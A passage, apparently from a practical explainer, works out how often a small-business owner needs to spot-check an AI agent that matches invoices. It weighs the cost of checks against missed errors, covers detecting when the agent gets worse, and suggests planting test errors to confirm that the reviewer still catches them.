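Going down another step, to reviewing one match in 20, would save her about $120 a month if the agent fails 0.5% of the time, after allowing for the errors she would no longer catch. But she would take longer to notice a decline, so she would miss about 12 more errors each time the agent got worse, at a cost of about $5,000. The extra step therefore pays only if the agent gets worse less than once every three and a half years. By comparison, Anthropic's programming agent got worse three times in the spring of 2026.

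If the cost of a check or an error changes, she can recalculate all this from the results she already has, but she needs new results if the agent, a tool or the mix of cases changes. READY, by Chatrath and colleagues, makes the same distinction.

The owner can start by checking one in ten ordinary domestic invoices, because suppliers confirmed all 200 of her invoice matches. Credit notes and foreign invoices start with full checking, and each needs its own run of 100. Every few months, a colleague should plant some errors to test whether she still catches 80%. If a check takes six minutes, each run of 100 takes at least ten hours, and she has to make time for that in her week before she starts to sample.
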